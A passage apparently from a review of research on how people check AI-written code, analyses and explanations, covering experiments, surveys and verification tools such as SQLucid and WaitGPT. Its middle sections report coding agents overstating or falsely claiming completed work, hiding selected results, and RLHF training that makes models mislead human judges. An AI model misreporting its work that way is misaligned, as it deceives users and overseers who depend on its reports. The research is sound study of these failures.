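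The exercises were short and had planted defects. Two thirds of the code was wrong when participants received it, which is far from typical of current agents. One participant said the stakes felt too low to justify more effort. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how checks fail than of how many errors programmers miss at work.

Programmers can have the AI write checks to catch errors they might miss, but someone has to judge whether the checks themselves are right. One kind of check is an assertion, a line of code stating a condition that should always hold, such as "the total is never negative". Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers could judge AI-written assertions. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74 percent of the time but incorrect ones only 49 percent,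 and they were similarly confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall, even though the programmers could compare them with the code.

### Analysts look at the data as well as the code

An analyst can also examine the data that goes into the code and the tables that come out. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched the 22 analysts mentioned earlier, who worked for a large software company, check an AI assistant's answers. The analysts could see an explanation in words, the code, the original data and a table for each main step. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses with an error. The researchers had selected these errors from real ones the assistant made.

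In 41 of the 52 checks, analysts started with the procedure, asking what the assistant had done. If they noticed a possible problem, they often turned to the data to see whether the result made sense. Different records exposed different errors:

- **Data tables.** A request for the top-rated Nivea products had left out a separate brand called "Nivea Men". One analyst noticed that brand in the data, where the assistant's code had not looked.
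- **The explanation.** Two analysts read that the assistant had filtered some flight records in the wrong order. One of them and a third analyst saw that it had misunderstood a column about hotel rankings.
- **A table and the code together.** One analyst wondered why an intermediate table contained flights from all times of day. The code showed that the assistant had ignored the time of day when it calculated the lowest prices.

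Knowledge of the world helped too. An analyst became suspicious of a list of Bollywood films when it included *Jurassic World*.

Following the procedure closely could also mislead people. One question asked how many items bought in November customers had returned. "Items" meant distinct products, but the assistant counted units. An analyst used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, found that the result matched, and accepted it. The analyst's expectation was based on the same misreading that the check was supposed to catch. A spreadsheet author has the same problem when she tests a formula against her own mistaken belief.

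Analysts didn't need to know Python to follow much of the assistant's work. One who had never used it planned the steps in SQL and compared them with the explanation and the comments in the code. Others understood the main points but felt unsure because they could not follow the details. Gu and colleagues conclude that knowing common operations such as filtering, merging and grouping helps, whatever language a person learned them in. Their participants had some advantages over ordinary users, since a practice task had shown them that the assistant made mistakes, and checking was their only job. But they were unfamiliar with the data and could not ask follow-up questions.

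The ten scientists in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* worked on their own data with Claude Science, an Anthropic product. They could read its code, but all ten inspected tissue images to judge the results, and eight had trouble following what the agent was doing. The agent produced 75 static charts and pictures, and four scientists opened their data in a separate image viewer. After a failed first attempt, one needed 24 minutes to get a working view. For these scientists, the best evidence was outside the code, and getting to it could be the slow part of the check.

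### What researchers say they do

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, mostly at American universities. Each account described one task and how the researcher decided whether the AI's output was acceptable. Most of these people program for their own research and not as a profession, so they are end users who can read code. Surveys cover more kinds of work than observational studies, which usually involve a few tasks done in front of a researcher, but they rely on people's own accounts.

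The researchers could classify 506 of the accounts, some of which mentioned several methods:

| Method reported | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart or other image | 16.2% |
| Relied on subject knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
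| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Had another person review it | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

Silent errors don't make code crash, so seeing that it runs doesn't rule them out. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, running the code was the only check the researcher mentioned. That may be enough if the task was to get rid of an error message, but a repair can also change the calculation. A quick look may be enough for a change to a chart's colors. One researcher admitted that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". Others were more careful, including one who made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them.

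The methods varied little with programming experience, but researchers with less than about four years of it tended to trust the AI more than their own ability to do the task, while more experienced ones trusted themselves more. Neither the choice nor the number of methods was reliably related to how confident they felt in their evaluation. That confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI and their own ability. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is consistent with this, and has the advantage that the people running it knew which code was wrong.

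These percentages are only approximate rates of checking. Somebody who wrote "I ran it" may also have examined the result, and somebody who wanted to seem diligent may have exaggerated. The survey dates from mid-2025, when most respondents were not using agents that can run and repair code by themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between the user and the AI from checks that bring in at least partly independent evidence. Running the code, looking at its output and asking the same AI about it are checks of the first kind. The second kind includes a hand calculation, an earlier result or a colleague's opinion. This distinction helps explain why so many checks fail. The analyst who miscounted the returned items had read the code carefully, but had no independent figure to compare with the answer.

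### Developers who review every change

Some professionals do read nearly all the code AI writes for them. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience use coding agents on their own tasks. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three, working on unfamiliar tasks, monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior but did not necessarily review the code. The last used the agent for explanations and wrote the code himself.

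The researchers say all nine reviewers were working in their own field. They compared old and new versions of the code, ran tests or tried out the program. The developers also kept the amount of new code manageable. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time, and a typical request in the study covered about two steps. A manager could work similarly by asking for one column of a budget and checking it before asking for the next.

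Huang and colleagues recorded whether developers reviewed the code, not what share of its errors they found, so their results do not contradict those of Dissanayake and colleagues. Each developer worked for 45 minutes while researchers watched and asked questions, which may have encouraged more careful review than usual. In a separate survey of 99 experienced developers, respondents said they felt a need to change the agent's code about half the time. Developers' willingness to review code is evidence about professional habits, but we can't infer from it that they catch most silent errors.

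Even these professionals reviewed less when the task was outside their expertise, as it always is for end users who ask for code they could not write.

### Vibe coding

Many people now build software without this kind of review. In vibe coding, they describe a program to an AI in ordinary language, run what it produces, and ask again if something looks wrong, instead of reading or systematically debugging the code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who work this way, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professional developers.

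All three groups tended to agree that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. They differed more in what they did when a problem appeared. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging, and more likely than both other groups to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45 percent of professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. The only people who said they never did were non-developers.

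Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap" because people recognize the risk but may lack the ability to deal with it. The gap was narrower than the name suggests, since the groups did not differ significantly in how often they said they ran code without checking it, reviewed or tested it, trusted code they did not fully understand, or asked the AI to find its own mistakes. These answers also don't measure how well anyone checked, because a non-developer and a professional can both report that they "review" the code and mean quite different things.

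Regular practice seems to matter more than job title. Once the researchers accounted for usage habits, which group people belonged to no longer predicted how they checked. People who spent more hours coding without AI reported checking more often and were less likely to reprompt instead of debugging. Practice may not have caused the difference, since careful people may also be more inclined to write their own code. But almost half of the non-developers never coded without AI, so they had little opportunity to build checking skills.

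### Learning to debug with an AI assistant

Bainbridge predicted that people who only supervise a machine would lose the skills they need when it fails, or never acquire them. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment complained that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The library, Trio, is a collection of ready-made code that helps programs handle several operations at once. Participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year. After two coding tasks, they took a quiz. Those who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use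 impaired debugging, code reading and understanding of the concepts, and that on average it did not save a significant amount of time.

How people used the assistant may matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or more, while those who delegated the coding scored below 40 percent. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn. But participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may already have been more motivated. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how programmers practice, also notes that these groups were small and that the researchers reported no formal test of the difference.

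The experiment shows that people learned less about something new, but finding out whether experienced programmers lose old skills would take a longer study. Learning less is still serious for oversight, because the developers who delegated their coding got working programs but would be less prepared to find the fault when the AI got a later one wrong. Nobody in this trial worked with spreadsheets, so the result may not carry over to formulas.

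### Checks that do not require reading code

People who can't read code can still use some of the checks that worked for programmers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 26 of the 28 successful repairs came after participants had examined a specific way the code might fail. The test for the missing refund required only a charge, an equal refund and the knowledge that they should cancel out, so it needed no Python. The manager could test her sales total similarly by adding a refund of 100 for the North region to a copy of the file and checking whether the total falls by 100.

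That test is informative only if the same procedure runs both times. A chatbot may use a different method the second time, so a correct result on the test file would be weak evidence that its original answer was right. A saved formula or script runs the same procedure each time, so the manager can test it even if she can't read it, which makes it worth keeping.

She also has to think of the refund. The beginners in the experiment could run the same tests as the advanced programmers, yet the share of silent defects they fixed was less than a third of the advanced programmers' share. Programmers seem to learn, among other things, where calculations tend to go wrong, such as at boundaries, with duplicates or when spellings differ. End users know their own business instead. A manager who sells Nivea products would probably notice a missing brand sooner than a programmer would, but the participants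 had to rely on a written description of somebody else's business. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well someone who knows the business but not the code would do.

Errors that appear only under conditions nobody thought to test are especially hard to find without reading the code. A programmer who reads a script may notice a line that discards every order above a certain amount, but a user who can only try examples will not find it unless one of her examples exceeds that amount.

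## Can people who cannot read code find errors from an explanation in words?

A user would be more likely to catch a script that drops large orders if it came with a plain-language description that mentioned the dropped orders. Chatbots and agents already write such descriptions, and for someone who can't read code they are often the only account of the method. But in the most direct test so far, ten business professionals read accurate descriptions of an AI model's analyses and did not reliably find any of the flaws.

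### Ten professionals and eight analyses

For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited people working in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data for decisions at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. Of 26 professionals in the study, 18 said they already used tools like ChatGPT to analyze data every day or every week.

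The data covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at a fictional television company. For each of eight tasks, the model wrote and ran code, then described its methods and results. Participants saw only the description. They restated the method in their own words, then listed every shortcoming they could find, including steps the AI should have taken. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants earned $8, and the top three got another $6.

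Every analysis had at least one flaw. Virk and Liu called a flaw safety-critical if it could lead directly to a bad decision. These are some of their examples:

| Task | Flaw | Knowledge that would reveal it | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Measures accuracy with a number, about 134 million, that is hard to interpret | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking | Yes |
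| Adjust the factors that drive sales to maximize them | Also adjusts competitors' online advertising | Marketing | Yes |
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tests only $1,000 | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking | Yes |
| Find what drives sales growth over several weeks | Ignores the delayed effects of earlier marketing | Technical knowledge | Yes |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignores holidays | Marketing | No |

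Participants found none of the flaws consistently, and everyone missed some of the safety-critical ones. In the table's second task, for example, the AI looked for the best advertising budget only within the range the company had already tried. Nobody asked what might happen if the company spent more, a question that takes no technical training.

Participants flagged explicit mistakes more often than omissions. When the AI had to add new variables that might help predict sales, no participant named a variable it had left out. Most also failed to notice that the explanation of the sales peaks ignored holidays, although seasons matter a great deal in marketing. Spreadsheet inspectors have the same weakness, and a description in words does little to correct it because it lists what the AI did, and the reader still has to think of what is missing.

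Some participants judged the general approach without examining the details. A marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in comparing two prediction models and did not question the figure of 134 million. A chief marketing officer objected to the same analysis, complaining that "we're just supposed to trust the results". Other criticisms were mistaken. One manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its prediction model than for building it, which is the opposite of normal practice.

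Still, the participants found 79 flaws between them, about 72 percent of which involved technical content. They criticized technical work despite their lack of training, but a company could not have relied on any one of them to catch a particular mistake.

### Numbered steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions because they were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because no other option came to mind. In a second survey, 18 people each judged eight descriptions divided into clear steps, four of which also offered two alternatives for every step. For example, where the AI had measured accuracy with the figure of 134 million, one alternative was the percentage of the variation in sales that the model explained.

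The clear steps helped most with the pricing task. Eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested a single price instead of the requested range, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the description also included alternatives, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives were mostly technical and may have distracted readers from this simple mismatch. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have encouraged more critical reading, but call this early evidence.

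These differences are based on very few people. If dividing the text into steps made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between eight of nine and five of ten about 9 percent of the time. The second survey also used newly generated descriptions, so their wording may explain part of the improvement.

### How far the result applies

These surveys used Llama 3.1 70B, an old model. Current models would probably avoid some of its flaws, such as testing one price when the user asked about a range. Users would then encounter errors less often, but the remaining errors wouldn't be easier to spot.

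The study may underestimate users. The participants knew the invented company only from a dataset, and might notice more in figures from their own work. The tasks were also broad, and the researchers decided what counted as a flaw, so another analyst might dispute a few of them. But people also have difficulty with familiar questions. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 people who brought their own data questions to Bing Chat, with a researcher helping to write the prompts. They still had trouble verifying the results, and long or vague answers overwhelmed them.

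Virk and Liu did not include a group that saw the code, so we can't tell how much seeing it would have helped participants. It might have helped people without training very little. *Vibe Coding in Practice*, a review by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), cites a study in which students in a first programming course succeeded in only 32.5 percent of tasks that tested whether they understood AI-written code. We also can't say that the professionals did worse than programmers would have, since the Python users in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also missed most silent defects.

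In other respects, the conditions were better for finding errors than those at work. Participants expected mistakes, had a financial incentive to find them and had no other task. Virk and Liu also checked every description, which no one does for ordinary users, and corrected any that did not describe the code accurately and fully. This let them measure how well people judge a method without inaccurate descriptions affecting the results.

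### When the description does not match the computation

A model's explanation may be unfaithful whether the model answered directly or ran code that the user can't read.

For direct answers, *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking a model to explain itself may change its answer. A manager who asks for a number, and later asks for it again with an explanation, may therefore get results from two different processes. The paper adds that explanations, like answers, can vary from run to run, which makes it hard to test whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

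Better models may give more faithful explanations, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to explain a decision by changing the input just enough to reverse it, then checks whether the change does reverse the decision. Each doubling of a model's size went with a 12-point rise in the share of explanations that passed. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of models but no clear trend among commercial ones. In one of their examples, a dilemma about swerving around pedestrians, a model's choice contradicted its own explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

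### Agents that misreport their work

Agents usually finish a task with a report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. That is the share of reports, not of claims. The reports contained almost six checkable claims on average, and some of the false ones were minor.

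The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. For example, one agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious security findings, but the search page still requested only 100. A user who did not know how many findings to expect could easily have taken the first 100 for the full list.

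*Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of failures in delegated work, found that 10.3 percent of users' reports involved an agent misstating what it had done. In one case, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user discovered that it had missed one. These reports include only the misstatements that somebody noticed.

An agent can also mislead by omission. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on misattributed numbers in AI-written research, describes an evaluation in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Even if every number came from a real run, a reader who saw only the best results would overestimate the method and could not tell from the numbers that they had been selected.

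*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents admit that they have not looked at everything. The researchers gave 12 recent models five review tasks, some involving code and others documents, such as a software team's list of planned work. The agents had to say how they had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

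Agents missed at least one whole file in 68 percent of the 1,140 runs. In 53 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27 percent it did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, while those that had opened every file missed 32 percent. More capable models read more files in some cases but were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

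The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so the percentages do not measure how often an agent misreports a typical office task. But if a spreadsheet user asks for the total of all the invoices in a folder and the agent skips three files, the total will still look plausible, and the agent may report that it included every invoice.

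Another AI model can sometimes do the comparison that the user cannot. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the agent's recorded actions. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model found 60 percent when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The detector needs a record of actions, so it could not check a direct answer. It also checks only whether the agent did what it claimed, not whether that was what the user wanted.

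### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Readers who have no record to check an answer against might still hope that an explanation would reveal its errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 American adults and difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

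| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When an answer had no sources, adding an explanation made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People also felt more confident and less curious. For right answers without sources, 71 percent said they were likely to ask a follow-up question when there was no explanation, compared with 28 percent when there was one. The drop was almost as large for wrong answers.

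The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the first row. The table therefore doesn't measure how often people accept an AI's mistakes in general, but it shows that an explanation can make a wrong answer more credible without helping people see the mistake.

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, easy explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, probably because they could check the explanations against the maze. An explanation of a fact mostly adds claims that the reader has to look up or take on trust. A description of a spreadsheet calculation has the same problem unless the user can match it to the cells.

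### Plausible plans

Some tools, such as Copilot's plan mode in Excel, describe what they will do before they start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Each task began with a written plan. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

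About half of the participants had to use the plans as they were. Depending on the task and the group, 79 to 97 percent of them trusted the flawed plans, almost as many as the 81 to 97 percent who trusted the correct ones.

The other participants could edit the plans, but this did not make their trust more accurate. Their edits slightly improved one flawed plan and made the correct plans somewhat worse on average. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, a small exploratory study from 2025, also found signs that letting a model refine its plan could increase people's trust without making them better at judging whether the plan was correct.

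The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models. One of the flaws depended on a technical detail. A user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one. The plan would have seemed sensible to anyone not thinking about this limit.

### Training on human approval

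Some researchers worry that training makes wrong answers harder to recognize. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a convincing mistake from a correct answer, this process can reward the mistake too.

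Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after this kind of training. For one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. For the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of their wrong answers:

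| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, rewarded by a model of human judgments on that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text, rewarded by a model of general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not put in less effort.

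Later work has weakened this result considerably. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found that the original code cut the texts so short that the model could not have worked out the correct answer to more than 85 percent of the questions. The reward models were not given the texts, so they could not recognize a correct answer either. This training could teach the model little except how to sound persuasive.

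Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected these problems for the version that used general chat preferences and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. With the shortened texts restored and the newer model kept, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

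Other evidence also suggests that training can make models more misleading. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study, found that training on human feedback increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and true statements that left a false impression. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94 percent of the reviews they left incomplete, so this training had not solved the problem for long reviews.

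### Errors that people caught without reading code

Some users catch false reports without reading code, often using only a number they already know. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent created four files for new tasks and reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14. The user asked how it could have jumped so far, and the agent counted again and found 10. Another user restarted a server after a supposed repair and saw the same error messages as before. The first user had to remember the starting number and the second had a visible symptom to look for, but users often have neither kind of clue when a sales total is wrong.

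Contradictions inside an explanation also help people find errors. Theta's wrong answer about South America was that more than two thirds of its people live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues still agreed with 70 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent. Only three wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

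Sources were more useful than explanations in that experiment, because they let participants check the answer against something other than the AI's own account. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked.

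Good explanations can help people who know some programming. Virk and Liu cite earlier studies in which non-expert programmers used plain-language descriptions to understand and repair AI-written code, especially when the descriptions avoided jargon and showed what happened as the code ran. Those studies mostly involved smaller, more specific tasks than deciding how a company should spend its advertising budget. Several of the marketing professionals asked for graphs and concrete figures instead of statistical terms, which they could have compared with what they knew.

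Users can also look at whether an agent admits to failure or incomplete work. *AgentSWE*, a 2026 test of agents that build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed success, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that users can mostly trust an admission of incomplete work and need to check claims of success.

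Users can start checking a calculation by checking which records it covers. A manager who asks for quarterly sales should get the number of orders and their total from the original file, since an agent can miscount its own work. She can then ask the AI how many orders it included and what it left out. If the totals for all regions do not add up to the total in the file, something is missing or counted twice. A matching total would not show that the AI put each order in the right region or used her definition of "sales".

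## Do displays of the intermediate steps help users find more errors?

A manager who compares order counts and regional totals has to think of those checks herself and ask for the figures. Researchers have built tools that do some of this work by splitting a calculation into steps and showing what each step does to the data. In five studies of such tools, users mostly liked them and often felt more confident or more in control, but only one tool, SQLucid, clearly reduced users' wrong answers.

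Gordon and colleagues call this kind of help "co-audit". They describe work with an AI model as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, gets a response and audits it. Co-audit tools help with the audit, as other tools help with the prompt. Users need this help partly because a model's mistakes differ from a person's. Someone checking a colleague's summary has some idea of what the colleague meant and which mistakes people usually make, but a model's error has no motive behind it. The right design depends on how often people check. A tool for every small answer has to be as quick as a spell checker, while a tool for a formal review can show much more.

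Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define verifiability as how well people's judgments of an AI's output match the truth. By that standard, a display that users find clear may still fail, and one that makes them more confident but no more accurate may do harm.

### Helper columns and groups of similar rows

*COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes an Excel add-in for people who never see the code behind a generated column. Suppose a user asks for a column of initials. The model writes code that joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names, and ColDeco describes this in words beside the sheet. Clicking "Expand" splits the calculation at its outermost operation and adds two helper columns, one with the first two initials and one with the last. Another click splits the first helper column further. If a person has no middle name, the column for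 the first two initials displays EMPTY in red, so the user can see where the calculation fails.

ColDeco also groups rows that the code treats alike. It labels the values in each row, including intermediate values, by simple properties such as whether a value is missing, true or positive, and puts rows with the same labels together. The user sees one example from each group and the group's size. In the initials example, nine people form one group and the two without middle names form another. The smaller group would be just as easy to spot in a table of ten thousand rows.

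This method would reveal some errors in the manager's sales total better than others. If a column marked which orders count toward the total, any refunds the code left out would form their own group, because their amounts are not positive. But if the code wrongly left out an order from 30 September, that order would share a group with orders from October, and ColDeco might show one of those as the example.

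The researchers tested the tool with 24 spreadsheet users from 12 professions, most of whom had at least moderate programming experience. Participants had up to seven minutes to judge each of four generated columns. Two columns were correct, and two had bugs that affected only a few rows. Everyone had the descriptions and row groups for all four tasks but had helper columns for only two.

Participants diagnosed the faulty columns correctly in 20 of 48 attempts, got the diagnosis wrong in 12, and ran out of time in 16. Helper columns brought no significant improvement. In one of the faulty tasks, 2 of 12 people were right and 6 were wrong with helper columns, compared with 7 right and 3 wrong out of 12 without them, but this difference was not significant either. The bug in that task was in the last of a chain of conditions, and users had to expand the calculation four times to reach it. On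 the correct columns, participants gave 43 right answers out of 48, but those tasks were simpler, and a person who approved everything would have got them all right.

Participants still rated each feature at about 4.5 out of 5. They rated the row groups highly even though several found them confusing, and one said, "I still don't know what it means." No group worked without ColDeco, because the researchers expected its features to be better than no tool. That expectation is open to question, since Galletta and colleagues had found that MBA students who could see a spreadsheet's formulas caught no more errors than those who could not.

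### Explanations that users can edit

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a display for database queries that also lets users correct the errors they find. The tool turns each part of a model-written query into a numbered step in plain English. It uses fixed rules to do this, so the steps describe the query faithfully, which a model's own explanation may not. Pointing at a column name in a step highlights that column in the database, and clicking a step's number runs the query up to that point and shows the result. If a step is wrong, users can rewrite it in their own words, and a model changes only that part of the query.

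In the paper's example, a social scientist named Alice asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. One step keeps only records from January, so Alice changes it to January through March. She also notices that no step mentions the year and adds one that does. The missing year is an omission error, which she can catch by comparing the list of steps with her question.

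Thirty people from one university used SQLucid and two older tools, with ten minutes per tool to work on eight questions. Of the older tools, MISP gave users multiple-choice questions about unclear points, and DIY let them change parts of the query through drop-down menus. All three tools used the same model, whose first query was wrong about half the time.

| Result | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
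| Finished tasks with a correct query | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Correct tasks out of 8, people who had never used SQL | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct tasks out of 8, people who knew the basics | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Correct tasks out of 8, people fluent in SQL | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

The number of tasks participants completed correctly differed significantly between the tools. With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL did almost as well as people fluent in it, so this study is the most encouraging of the five for end users.

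If the tasks that people finished started with the same share of wrong queries as the whole set, SQLucid's users reduced that share from about 52 percent to 15 percent, repairing roughly 70 percent of the faulty queries. By the same estimate, DIY's users repaired fewer than 40 percent. But people using the older tools may have noticed more errors than they could repair, since they couldn't add a missing step with a drop-down menu. The experiment therefore shows that SQLucid helped people get correct queries, but not how much of the benefit came from finding errors rather than fixing them.

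A smaller test with eight people compared the full tool with versions that lacked some features. With only the explanation in words, 81.6 percent of finished tasks were correct. Adding highlighting and intermediate results raised this only to 84.3 percent, but people finished 6.4 tasks instead of 4.9. Seeing the data seems mainly to have made them faster.

The SQLucid paper's first author, an expert user of the tool, got 89 of 100 tasks right with it. Five of the 11 failures came from misunderstandings. In one, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored "France". That step would have seemed right to anyone who did not look at the data.

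### A diagram of the running code

Xie, Zheng and colleagues first interviewed eight people who used ChatGPT to analyze data (*WaitGPT*, 2024). Seven hardly ever opened the code while ChatGPT was writing it, and most found it hard to check afterwards.

As the model writes code, WaitGPT draws it as a diagram. Each table, operation and result appears as a box, and lines connect the boxes in order. The tool runs the code one line at a time and records the size of the table after each operation, so users can see when a filter removes most of the rows. They can also open the data behind a box, change a setting in it, or ask the model about that operation alone.

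Twelve postgraduates each judged ten analyses, five with the diagram and five with ordinary code that had a comment on each line. Six of the ten analyses contained an error. Six people judged each one with the diagram and six without it:

| Error in the AI's code | Right verdicts with the diagram | Right verdicts with code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts values as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Misses a condition for grouping | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
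| Misses a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Does not remove duplicates (employee data) | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Does not remove duplicates (flight data) | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Combines values in the wrong way | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

In total, participants judged 24 of 36 faulty analyses correctly with the diagram and 21 of 36 without it. Xie and colleagues report no significance test for these results, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The whole gain came from the sorting error, which people could see by opening the table.

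Four of the six errors were omissions, and users found these in 14 of 24 cases both with and without the diagram. One task, for example, asked for the ten employees with the highest salaries "currently", and the code did not exclude people on leave. The diagram showed each operation the code performed, so it had no box for the missing filter.

The ratings were much more favorable. Participants reported significantly less mental effort with the diagram, and 10 of the 12 said they were more confident the result was correct.

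### Editable assumptions

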